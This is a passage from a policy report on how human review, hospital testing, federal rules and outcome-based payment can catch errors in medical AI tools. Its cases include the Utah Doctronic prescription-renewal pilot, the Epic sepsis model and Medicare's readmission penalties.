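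Other accounts differ. Fortune (2026) and Medical Economics (2026) report that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each drug category. If the categories are the nine classes in the contract's drug list, the first stage would cover 2,250 renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a check on 10% of cases.

A review of 250 cases can easily miss rare errors. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake in one out of every 500 renewals, there is a 61% chance that 250 reviews will include none. With 1,250 reviews, the chance falls to 8%. Utah also requires Doctronic to show consistent safety before it can leave each stage, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

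In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor agreed with most of the rest, bringing the total to 97%. Doctors thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to about 22 doubtful renewals and 87 unnecessary referrals. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals.

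These results come from Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the AI looks up which drugs pharmacies have dispensed to the patient, but a full medical record might also show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. A doctor who reads only the AI's file can't catch errors caused by gaps in it, so 97% agreement is weak evidence that such errors are rare.

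The memorandum proposes that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, but it doesn't recommend making access to full records compulsory. It points out that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and that many ordinary renewals also get little scrutiny because a covering doctor works through a queue of requests. For riskier drugs, it proposes more human involvement. Patients on certain blood thinners, for instance, would see a doctor after about 90 days and then have a doctor review their treatment twice a year.

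Doctronic charges patients $4 per renewal. According to Medical Economics, the fee is meant to cover identity checks and medical records, although the company's proposal to the state promised that users wouldn't pay for identity checks. The contract makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring, and its own doctors do the reviewing, so the company presumably pays them. A two-minute review costs $6.67, more than the whole fee. Reviewing 10% of renewals would cost an average of 67 cents per renewal. Doctronic therefore has a strong financial reason to reach the third stage, and it earns nothing extra for reviewing more than the contract requires.

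Liability could have the opposite effect. When Utah examined Doctronic's terms of service, it found a clause excluding the company's liability for malpractice and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memorandum proposes deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

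Doctors outside the company have had less influence. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the programme immediately, warning that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board is only advisory, and the Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That would no longer be true in the third stage. The state can still change or end the agreement at any time.

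In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing all renewals and that the company expected to fully automate them soon. By October, Utah was also running pilots with three other companies, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

### What a payer could verify

Time is the easiest feature of a review to check. Software can record how long a reviewer had a case open, and that log would have revealed reviews of 1.2 seconds. The log is much less useful for distinguishing a careful two-minute review from a distracted one. More time also wouldn't have helped the Utah doctors find a diagnosis that wasn't in the file.

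Reviewers' independence probably matters more. Timestamps can show whether reviewers recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's, as in the earlier example of the retinal clinic. A payer can also ask whether they opened any records beyond the AI's summary. And it can pay reviewers who don't work for the company that profits from the decision, which WISeR doesn't do.

A payer can check a reviewer's authority by looking at what happened after the reviewer disagreed with the software. If a WISeR clinician marked 50 proposed refusals as wrong and the company issued 40 of them anyway, the review had little force. But the payer shouldn't set a target for how often reviewers disagree, because they could meet it by overruling the software on cases that don't matter.

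A fee per review pays the most to a clinic that reviews everything, so it is hard to combine with choosing the right cases to review. MASAI's approach fits better with a fixed budget for the whole screening service. The payer could then use the software's risk scores to check that high-risk cases got two readers.

Unlike these checks, planted errors could show whether reviewers catch mistakes. A payer could add 20 cases with known AI errors to each reviewer's queue over a year and require the reviewer to catch at least 13. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors would fail about 3% of the time. One who catches 45%, close to the rate for very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, would pass about 6% of the time. At $6.67 per review, each reviewer's time would cost about $133 a year, plus the cost of preparing the cases.

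The planted cases would have to resemble the software's real mistakes, or reviewers would learn to recognise them. Someone would also have to withdraw each one before it affected a patient's care. Medicare couldn't easily pay for this through a billing code, since a planted case has no patient to name on the claim. Medicare could instead make a passing score a condition of payment, or write the test into contracts like those for WISeR. Utah could do the same with Doctronic, but it would have to keep enough doctors reviewing renewals in the third stage for the test to be possible.

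## Who pays for validation and monitoring after installation?

Planted errors test the people who check an AI tool, but someone also has to test the tool itself on the hospital's own patients, before installation and repeatedly afterwards. Medicare pays no fee for that work, and the MIPS credit for it is small, but most hospitals that use predictive AI say they do some of it.

### How many hospitals test their AI

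*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Paige Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 American Hospital Association survey used predictive models, such as programs that estimate a patient's risk of a fall or a serious infection. Of these, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had evaluated them for bias, for example by checking whether one racial group got more false alarms than another.

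*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy, 74% had tested at least a few for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored at least a few after installation. The shares that had done so for all or most of their models were 71%, 57% and 58%, respectively.

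By that stricter count, the 2023 figures were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, almost the same as Nong's. So the 61% that news reports often quote is probably the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models. Another 17% tested some or a few.

Only roughly 3% of hospitals said they did no monitoring at all, and about 18% answered "don't know". The survey goes to whoever knows most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, any monitoring that happens probably has little influence on what the hospital buys or switches off.

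Hospitals differ more than the averages suggest. The last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI and appear to count those that checked all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital, 2024 | Uses predictive AI | Tested accuracy | Tested bias | Monitored after installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
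| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Belonging to a system seems to matter more than a hospital's size. This fits the fixed-cost formula, since a system can test a model once and spread the cost over all its hospitals. System membership may also explain the high for-profit figures, because a few chains own many of those hospitals and one central team's work could account for dozens of answers.

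About 33% of all system hospitals use predictive AI without reporting that they monitor most of it, compared with about 23% of all independent hospitals, because a much larger share of system hospitals use predictive AI. Independent hospitals are therefore not necessarily the main source of unmonitored AI.

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test AI models locally, as were those that built their own models. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works, describes a growing digital divide between richer and poorer hospitals. Staffing may explain some of the difference in testing, because a hospital that can build a model already employs people who can test one.

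Reimbursing hospitals' costs evidently isn't enough to ensure that they monitor their AI. Medicare generally pays critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, 101% of their reasonable costs instead of a fixed rate, so it would presumably cover its share of an analyst's salary. Yet only 47% of those using predictive AI monitor all or most of it, compared with 61% of other hospitals. Critical access hospitals may have nobody to hire, and Medicare's share would leave the rest of the salary unpaid.

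All these figures are self-reported, and only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. The survey covered whether hospitals had evaluated their models, but not how recently or thoroughly they had done so, or what they did about the results.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of what local testing can find involves a model that Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, included in its software. The model scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although there was little published evidence from outside the company on how well it worked.

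Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. They checked how well its scores predicted which patients developed sepsis, using an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended.

| Result at Michigan | Number of stays |
|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model flagged the patient | 6,971 |
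| Model flagged a patient who developed sepsis | 843 |
| Model missed a patient who developed sepsis | 1,709 |

The model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had it. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics, the group an alert could help most. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher score to the one with sepsis 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

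Epic replied that the researchers hadn't accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This reply partly supports local validation, because a hospital can't tune a model without testing it. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and made it rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. These changes probably improved the model, but they also moved more of the work to the hospitals.

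Later research at Michigan showed how much the result of a test depends on its design. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model's scores seem to have reflected doctors' suspicions. A hospital that ran only the first test could have concluded that the model worked well.

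Michigan's researchers did the validation work, and every other hospital with the model could use the findings for free. But those hospitals couldn't assume their own results would match. Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the model's accuracy varied considerably among nine hospitals in a single network.

A hospital has some financial reason to look for this kind of fault. At Michigan, 6,128 of the flagged stays involved no sepsis. If a nurse earning $60 an hour spent five minutes on each, the false alarms would take 511 hours and cost about $30,600. Managers would be less likely to notice the missed cases, because a patient the model misses looks like any other patient who develops sepsis.

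### What testing costs

Published cost estimates are scarce and cover different things. At Stanford, Jonathan Lu and colleagues (2022) audited two models that help doctors decide which patients to talk to about end-of-life care. They checked accuracy in different groups of patients, which required collecting doctors' judgements about those patients. The audits took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $11,500, or $5,750 per model.

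Other estimates are far higher because they include installation. Mark Sendak and colleagues (2017) put the cost of a kidney disease model at Duke University's health system at about $220,000, including preparing the data and connecting the model to the record system. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, has cited an estimate of $300,000 to $500,000 for vetting and implementing a complex new algorithm.

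| Estimate | One-off cost per model | Per admission, 40,000 a year | Per admission, 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford audit, staff time only | $5,750 | $0.14 | $5.75 |
| Duke kidney model, with installation | $220,000 | $5.50 | $220 |
| Cohen's range, with installation | $300,000–$500,000 | $7.50–$12.50 | $300–$500 |

A small hospital could plausibly afford the first kind of work but not the others. Most hospitals buy models that their record supplier has already connected, so the Stanford figure may be closer to what they would pay for a basic check. That figure leaves out software, management time and the cost of fixing any problems the audit finds.

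Nobody seems to have published a good annual figure for monitoring a single tool. If repeating the Stanford audit each year took as long as the first audit, a hospital with 30 models would need 1,725 hours a year, nearly the hours of a full-time analyst. Jain and colleagues describe hospital IT budgets as "anemic", with little room for AI after equipment, security and staff, and hospitals would have to pay the analyst from the same budget.

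Small hospitals also have too few cases to detect small changes in a model's performance, and more money wouldn't fix that. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and Michigan's sepsis rate would have about 66 cases. If the model caught 22 of them, the hospital could say with reasonable confidence that the model's true sensitivity was between about 22% and 45%. That would be enough to show that the model missed most cases, but not to detect a drop in sensitivity from 33% to 28% after an update.

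### What the law requires

FDA rules create some duties after a device goes on sale. Manufacturers must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the agency. Hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused or contributed to, and must tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. Doctors' offices are exempt, including primary care practices that screen for diabetic retinopathy.

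These rules work best when someone can see that the device failed. They don't generally require a hospital or manufacturer to measure an AI tool's error rate at each site. The FDA can order studies of some devices after they go on sale, or attach conditions when it authorises a new type of device, but it uses these powers selectively. Much decision-support software falls outside FDA review, and Epic's sepsis model reached hospitals without FDA authorisation.

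A different federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), has regulated some of that software through its certification of electronic health records. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), since January 2025 certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including who built and paid for it, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to manage these tools' risks.

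Medicare helped enforce this through its payment rules, without paying a fee for oversight. Hospitals that don't use certified records lose three-quarters of their annual increase in Medicare's inpatient rates. Record suppliers therefore needed certification to keep their customers, and they had to disclose the 31 facts to get it.

ONC is now ending the requirement. Its final rule, HTI-5, removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). One of the revisions ends the disclosures, developers' duty to update them, and certification audits of how developers monitor models for performance drift (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The disclosure duty will end within weeks, since the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, with a few amendments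 following on January 1 (GAO, 2026, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

ONC argued that clinicians rarely looked at the disclosures while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule. That rule requires organisations that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in their decision-support tools, but not to measure whether a tool is accurate for everyone.

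Most people who commented on the change opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some said that the real readers of the disclosures were the hospital staff who choose AI tools and check their safety. This is a good objection, because even if a committee reads the disclosures only once, it does so before a purchase, when they matter most. The committee can also compare later results with the disclosures, as Michigan's researchers did with Epic's accuracy figures.

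ONC accepted a similar argument elsewhere in the rule, where it had proposed to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after providers objected. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, reports that small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to get such features into contracts. These providers presumably have no more power to demand validation data for a sepsis model.

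The rule will probably make it more expensive for hospitals to test their AI, though it doesn't stop them from testing, and no federal certification rule had required them to. Suppose 2,000 hospitals use the same model, and each now spends 20 hours a year, at $100 an hour, getting information that the developer used to publish. Together they would spend $4 million a year on questions that the developer could answer once. HHS estimates that the whole rule will save developers $108.1 million a year, but the disclosures account for only part of that.

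### Who else could pay

| Who does the work | Who funds it | Effect on Medicare payment |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Its own budget | None, apart from any MIPS credit for its clinicians |
| The vendor, under contract | Hospitals, through the price | None |
| The ACR's registry | Fees from participating practices | No extra payment for a scan |
| The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI | Hospitals' fees and the coalition's members | None while the scheme is voluntary |
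| A public body | Taxpayers | Depends on the conditions it sets |

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 disclosures into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every update. A large health system may manage this, but a small hospital will find it harder, particularly when the model comes with its record system, as it does for 80% of hospitals that use predictive AI. A small hospital can hardly threaten to replace its record system over one sepsis model. A vendor that monitors its own product also has a reason to choose tests that make the product look good.

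Vendors can still make hospitals' own testing cheaper. Jain and colleagues report that Epic has released evaluation software, with code from two academic groups. Chang and colleagues found that, among hospitals using AI, 63% of those with the leading health-record supplier, presumably Epic, monitored all or most of their models, compared with 49% of those with other suppliers. The software may have contributed to this difference, but Epic's customers also tend to be larger and richer.

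A registry spreads the cost of analysis over many practices. The ACR's registry, Assess-AI, collects the outputs of imaging software and information from radiologists' reports, and lets each practice compare itself with others. This should reveal a site where the software's outputs suddenly start to differ from the radiologists' reports. It is less good at revealing errors that the radiologists accept, because high agreement may partly reflect their deference to the software, as in Dratsch's experiment. A registry would need biopsy results or later diagnoses to find those errors.

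The Joint Commission could put more pressure on hospitals, because it accredits most American hospitals and Medicare accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets the conditions for treating Medicare patients. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance recommending local validation, continuing monitoring and confidential reporting of AI safety events. The guidance is voluntary, and the two organisations planned to follow it with a voluntary certification.

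If the Joint Commission made monitoring a condition of accreditation, a hospital that refused would risk far more money than it would by losing a few MIPS points. It could switch to another accreditor or to a state inspection, but few hospitals would do that to avoid a few thousand dollars of testing. However, a single standard could suit large systems and lead small hospitals to give up useful software. Inspectors might also check only that a monitoring policy exists.

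A public body is the best candidate to fund work on questions that no single hospital can answer. The consortium that pooled mammograms to study CAD is a good precedent. A similar network could test the most widely used hospital models each year at a few dozen sites of different kinds and publish the results. Each hospital would still have to check its own data feeds and equipment, but it would know which faults to look for.

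Medicare can also get monitoring data through its contracts, as it does in WISeR. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI there approved 62% of requests in Texas, and clinicians' review raised the share to 84%. The public has these figures only because CMS kept records. They show that reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

### Monitoring without payment or a mandate

The survey figures count against the view that unpaid oversight disappears. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of AI-using hospitals that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share that tested for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Medicare didn't pay for either kind of testing, and the disclosure requirement didn't start until January 2025. Developers may have been preparing for it, which could have made testing easier. But many hospitals evidently had other reasons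 to test, such as professional duty, fear of lawsuits or not wanting to waste money on bad software.

Management interest has also grown. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* describes a 2025 survey in which nearly 70% of health systems' finance chiefs reported some governance structure for AI, up from 40% a year earlier. But a committee is cheap to set up, and having one doesn't show that anyone measures error rates.

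These surveys can't show whether monitoring lasts. The question about monitoring first appeared in 2024, and a hospital that checked a model once, a month after installing it, could answer yes. Interest in a new tool is usually highest in its first year, and monitoring is harder to sustain later, when the analyst leaves or the hospital has to cut its budget.

Researchers could learn more by asking hospitals, for each model, when they last measured its performance, how many hours that took, and whether they changed or switched off the model as a result. Surveying the same hospitals for several years would show which ones stopped monitoring, and whether they stopped after losing money. A hospital that monitors well should occasionally find a model worth switching off, so one that has run 30 models for five years without changing any of them probably isn't monitoring them closely.

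The end of the disclosure rule offers a natural experiment because it affects models that come with certified records but not models that hospitals build themselves, whose training data and validation they already know. If the same hospitals test suppliers' models less after December 2026 but test their own as much as before, the loss of disclosure would be a likely cause. Researchers would need separate testing figures for each kind of model from before the change, which the published 2024 results don't provide.

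## Can payment for results reveal harm?

Paying only for good results would push providers to deal with harmful software only if the harm showed up in the results that Medicare measures. If it did, the provider would lose money and have to fix the tool or stop using it, so Medicare might not need to ask whether anyone tests the software.

### How many patients it takes to see a harm

Imagine a program that adjusts blood pressure drugs and raises the share of patients who suffer a serious injury from 1.0% to 1.5%. To detect the increase by comparing patients who have the program with similar patients who don't, each group needs n patients:

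n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.010 and p₂ is 0.015. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting apparent increases and decreases alike. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real, known as 80% power. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two rates, and the final term is the gap between them. The result is 7.84 × 0.024675 ÷ 0.000025, or about 7,700 patients in each group. By the end, about 77 people in one group and 116 in the other would have been seriously injured. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a rise to only 1.25% would take about 28,000 patients in each group.

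A provider with 1,000 patients in each group would expect 15 injuries in one group and 10 in the other, and would have about one chance in six of detecting the difference. If it knew in advance that the normal rate was exactly 1.0%, a single group of about 3,500 patients would be enough, but normal rates drift over time.

Benefits are much easier to detect than harms. If patients' changes in systolic blood pressure have a standard deviation of 15 mm Hg, about 140 patients per group are enough to detect an average improvement of 5 mm Hg.

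An error can even improve the average. Suppose the program lowers blood pressure by 8 mm Hg in 995 patients, but gives five others a double dose that lowers theirs by 50. The average fall is then 8.2 mm Hg instead of 8. A patient whose blood pressure drops from 150 to 100 and who faints would also count as meeting a target of "below 130". Other drug errors, such as one that damages the kidneys, may not affect blood pressure.

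Case review doesn't depend on these numbers. A pharmacist who notices that the program has combined two drugs dangerously can tell from that one case that something is wrong, although reviewers miss many errors.

Medicare could learn more than any one provider by pooling results. Fifty providers with 1,000 patients each would give it data on 50,000 patients, but it would need to know which program and version each patient had. Outcome payments don't require that information, because they depend on each provider's total results.

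### Medicare's penalty for readmissions

The longest American test of such payments in hospitals is probably the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. Congress created it in 2010 to cut Medicare's payments to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days. Penalties began in October 2012 and at first covered patients treated for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. In 2018 they averaged $217,000 per penalised hospital and could not exceed 3% of a hospital's base inpatient payments.

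MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018) found that the raw readmission rate fell between 2010 and 2016 by 3.0 percentage points for heart attack, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia, compared with an average of 0.7 for conditions outside the programme. MedPAC concluded that the penalties contributed to the decline.

Medicare sets penalties using risk-adjusted rates, which compare a hospital's readmissions with the number expected for patients as sick as its own. If 20% of patients return and the expected rate is also 20%, the adjusted rate is 20%. If the hospital lists more diagnoses and the expected rate rises to 21%, the adjusted rate falls to about 19%, even though just as many patients came back.

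Something like this happened nationally. University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* reports that Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues attributed 63% of the apparent reduction in readmissions to the coding of diagnoses. The number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39% at hospitals in the programme and 20% at others. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this was gaming. *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, by Ody, Msall and colleagues, gives an administrative explanation. Medicare's electronic claim had room for nine or ten diagnoses until a new version allowed 25. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later, 70% listed 11 or more. Counting only the first nine diagnoses before and after the change shrank the fall in adjusted readmissions by 48%.

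Coding can't explain the fall in raw rates, but some returning patients no longer counted as readmissions. A hospital can keep a patient under "observation", formally as an outpatient, often on the same ward and with the same staff. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, found that readmissions for the three conditions fell by 1.48 percentage points without counting observation stays and by 0.66 with them counted. With those stays included, the three conditions improved no more than other conditions did. MedPAC had judged that observation stays offset only a small part of the fall. Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, report that in 2025 the official measure still left out observation stays and emergency department visits.

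Ody and colleagues also found that readmissions fell by similar proportions at hospitals and for conditions that the penalties didn't cover. They concluded that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere, by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) provides the best evidence for a real effect. It compares hospitals that faced stronger and weaker incentives under the penalty formula. Gupta attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to hospitals' response to the penalty, and also finds fewer deaths from heart attacks. About half of the decrease in readmissions came from better care, and the rest came from hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively. The penalty probably improved care, but a payer looking only at the readmission rate couldn't have distinguished better care from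 selective admission.

### Did more patients die?

A patient who dies at home doesn't count as a readmission, so some doctors feared that the penalty would reward hospitals for keeping out people who needed to be admitted. Two large studies reached opposite conclusions.

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) divided 8.3 million hospital stays from 2005 to 2015 into four 30-month periods. It tested whether deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster after the program was announced and after the penalties began than between the first two periods. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) plotted adjusted monthly death rates from 2006 to 2014 and looked for a bend in the trend at each date.

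| Deaths within 30 days of discharge | Extra rise between 30-month periods | Change in monthly trend (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, after announcement | 0.22 points | 0.006 points (−0.002 to 0.015) |
| Heart failure, after penalties began | 0.25 points | −0.005 points (−0.018 to 0.009) |
| Pneumonia, after announcement | 0.22 points | −0.005 points (−0.012 to 0.002) |
| Pneumonia, after penalties began | 0.40 points | 0.005 points (−0.007 to 0.017) |

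All the increases in the middle column are statistically significant, and an increase of 0.25 percentage points means one more death for every 400 patients discharged. None of the changes in the last column is significant, and Khera and colleagues point out that heart failure deaths were already rising before the programme. Neither study found an increase in deaths after heart attacks.

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For heart failure after the announcement, the upper end of Khera's interval is an extra rise of 0.015 points a month, which would average roughly 0.2 points over 30 months. Wadhera found an increase of about that size, so Khera's result doesn't rule it out.

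On the other hand, Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission, a measure that includes deaths in hospital. Including them matters because deaths can shift between the hospital stay and the period after discharge. In Khera's unadjusted figures for pneumonia, deaths in hospital fell from 5.3% to 4.0% and deaths in the month after discharge rose from 7.6% to 8.6%, but the combined rate stayed at about 13.2%. For heart failure, the combined rate rose from 12.7% to 13.6%.

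MedPAC attributes the increase in deaths among heart failure patients to hospitals admitting fewer mild cases, which made the average patient sicker. After risk adjustment, it found that deaths fell for all three conditions. However, that adjustment relies on recorded diagnoses, which had become more numerous for reasons unrelated to health. MedPAC's stronger evidence is that hospitals with larger falls in readmissions also tended to have slightly larger falls in deaths. A large increase in deaths seems unlikely, but a small one remains possible for heart failure. Researchers couldn't settle the question, even with millions of records, because Medicare introduced the programme everywhere at once, without a randomised comparison group.

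Medicare could have included deaths in the measure. *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint* tested this with 344,565 admissions to 204 hospitals. The combined measure counted patients who died in hospital or were readmitted within seven days. Hospitals' adjusted odds of a bad result ranged from 0.48 to 1.66 on this measure, compared with 0.69 to 1.43 for readmissions alone. Combining the two removes any reward for a death that prevents a readmission. But it treats death and a short return to hospital as equally bad, and this version would still miss deaths at home.

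Other payments for outcomes have had modest results. Cochrane's *Pay for performance*, a 2019 review of 27 studies of six hospital programmes, found that patients' outcomes improved very slightly or not at all, though the evidence was of very low certainty. It found no data on adverse effects. Fierce Healthcare's *As MACRA ramps up, study says no evidence pay-for-performance improves outcomes* reports that a review of 69 studies outside hospitals found some better processes of care but no consistent improvement in health.

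A newer programme for kidney disease did better on its chosen measures. *Nephrologists Weigh Wins, Losses From 5 Years of Value-Based Kidney Care* (McNulty, 2026) reports that in 2023 the programme raised "optimal" starts to dialysis by 31% and home dialysis by 10%. Net Medicare spending rose by $304.8 million, mainly because of the incentive payments.

### Patients the measure gets wrong

A provider can look successful by choosing patients who were going to improve anyway. Someone whose systolic pressure usually averages 145 may have a reading of 158 on a bad day. If a provider enrols them that day and records 143 a year later, it can report a 15-point reduction without having helped them. Averaging several starting readings from different days would reduce this problem but slow enrolment. A randomised control group, like the one CMS may use in ACCESS, shows how much patients would have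 improved anyway, but it requires withholding the programme from some of them.

Risk adjustment is the usual safeguard against providers avoiding sick patients, but it becomes less accurate when providers supply the diagnoses. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* found that the extra diagnosis slots made hospital patients suddenly look sicker but improved predictions of readmission by only about 1%. Since October 2018, Medicare has also adjusted for poverty by comparing hospitals' readmissions with those of hospitals serving similar shares of low-income patients. This protects hospitals that serve poorer patients, but it may also excuse worse care, since MedPAC cites research in which such hospitals had worse results even after accounting for differences in their patients.

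Harm can go unrecorded when patients drop out, even if they count as failures, as they do in ACCESS. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients drop out, and serious injuries affect 1% of those who stay and 5% of those who leave. That makes eight injuries among those who stay and ten among those who leave, a true rate of 1.8%, but the provider's records show 1.0%. Counting the 200 as failures may cost the provider money, but it doesn't reveal the injuries among them.

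Medicare can search its own claims for hospital stays and deaths at little cost, but claims don't capture every injury. It could also phone patients at random. If it reached 60 of the 200 patients, it would have about a 97% chance of speaking to at least one of the ten who were injured. At 15 minutes per call and $60 an hour, the 60 calls would cost $900. The chance would be lower if injured patients were harder to reach.

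### Harms that arrive late or have several causes

A payment that depends on 12 months of results can't reflect kidney damage that appears in the third year. Medicare could withhold the money for longer, but providers would have to finance the delay. Withholding $144 per patient for another two years would cost a provider about $30 in interest at 10% a year. Small companies would find this hardest, and some might close before the harm appeared. Providers also learn less from late penalties. Medicare based its 2018 readmission penalties on patients discharged between July 2013 and June 2016. An AI provider penalized after a similar delay might already have replaced its software several times.

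Attributing an injury to a particular treatment is harder still. For example, a patient's family doctor might prescribe a painkiller that raises blood pressure. An ACCESS provider's software responds with a higher dose of a blood pressure drug, and a cardiologist adds another. The patient then faints and breaks a hip. PHTI argues that outcome payment requires results that are "measurable, validated, and directly attributable to an intervention", and this injury isn't clearly attributable to any of the three prescribing decisions. The ACCESS deduction for substitute care elsewhere helps Medicare avoid paying twice, but it doesn't establish who caused an injury.

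As a safeguard, an independent doctor could investigate each serious injury using all the providers' records. If 15 in every 1,000 patients were injured and each investigation took an hour at $200 an hour, this would cost $3 per patient. A two-minute review of every patient each month would cost $80 per patient a year. However, the investigation comes after the injury, and some causes will remain unclear. Comparing randomly chosen groups with and without the software avoids assigning blame in each case, but it needs the thousands of patients in the earlier calculation.

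It's too early to tell how well any of these safeguards work in ACCESS, because its first full-year results aren't due until 2027. Landi reported in September that CMS had already decided to add more conditions. Nobody seems to have published early figures on harms, dropout or audits. Alliance for Care at Home's *ACCESS Model Overview* describes planned audits of outcomes, use of services, billing and data, which could help find injuries if CMS looks for them.

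### When outcome payment can replace review

Paying for outcomes has the best chance of replacing case review when an error soon worsens the measured result and the provider can still correct it. Adjusting a familiar blood pressure drug within narrow limits is a good example. If the software chooses too low a dose, the patient's readings stay high and the provider can raise the dose the next month. Patients also need to be at low risk and easy to follow, and the measure should count readings that are too low as well as too high.

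Most other uses need separate monitoring, because a provider that meets its targets can keep its full payment even if its software has caused several serious injuries. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, warns that many practices lack the data systems that payment for results requires. Medicare would therefore probably have to do some of the monitoring itself, by pooling data on injuries and deaths for each version of the software.

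A clinic with 1,000 patients might see one fatal bleed from a blood thinner in a year, and it couldn't tell from that one death whether the software was making such bleeds more common. Pooling results across clinics might show this, but only after some patients had been harmed. For decisions that can cause sudden and permanent harm, such as starting a blood thinner in someone with failing kidneys, a provider would still need a qualified person to check the case beforehand.

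## Applying the medical lessons to other AI markets

Medicare could pool data on injuries and deaths for each version of an AI program because thousands of clinics send it claims in the same format. A bank that buys a chatbot, or a city that buys software to sort benefit applications, doesn't belong to a system like this.

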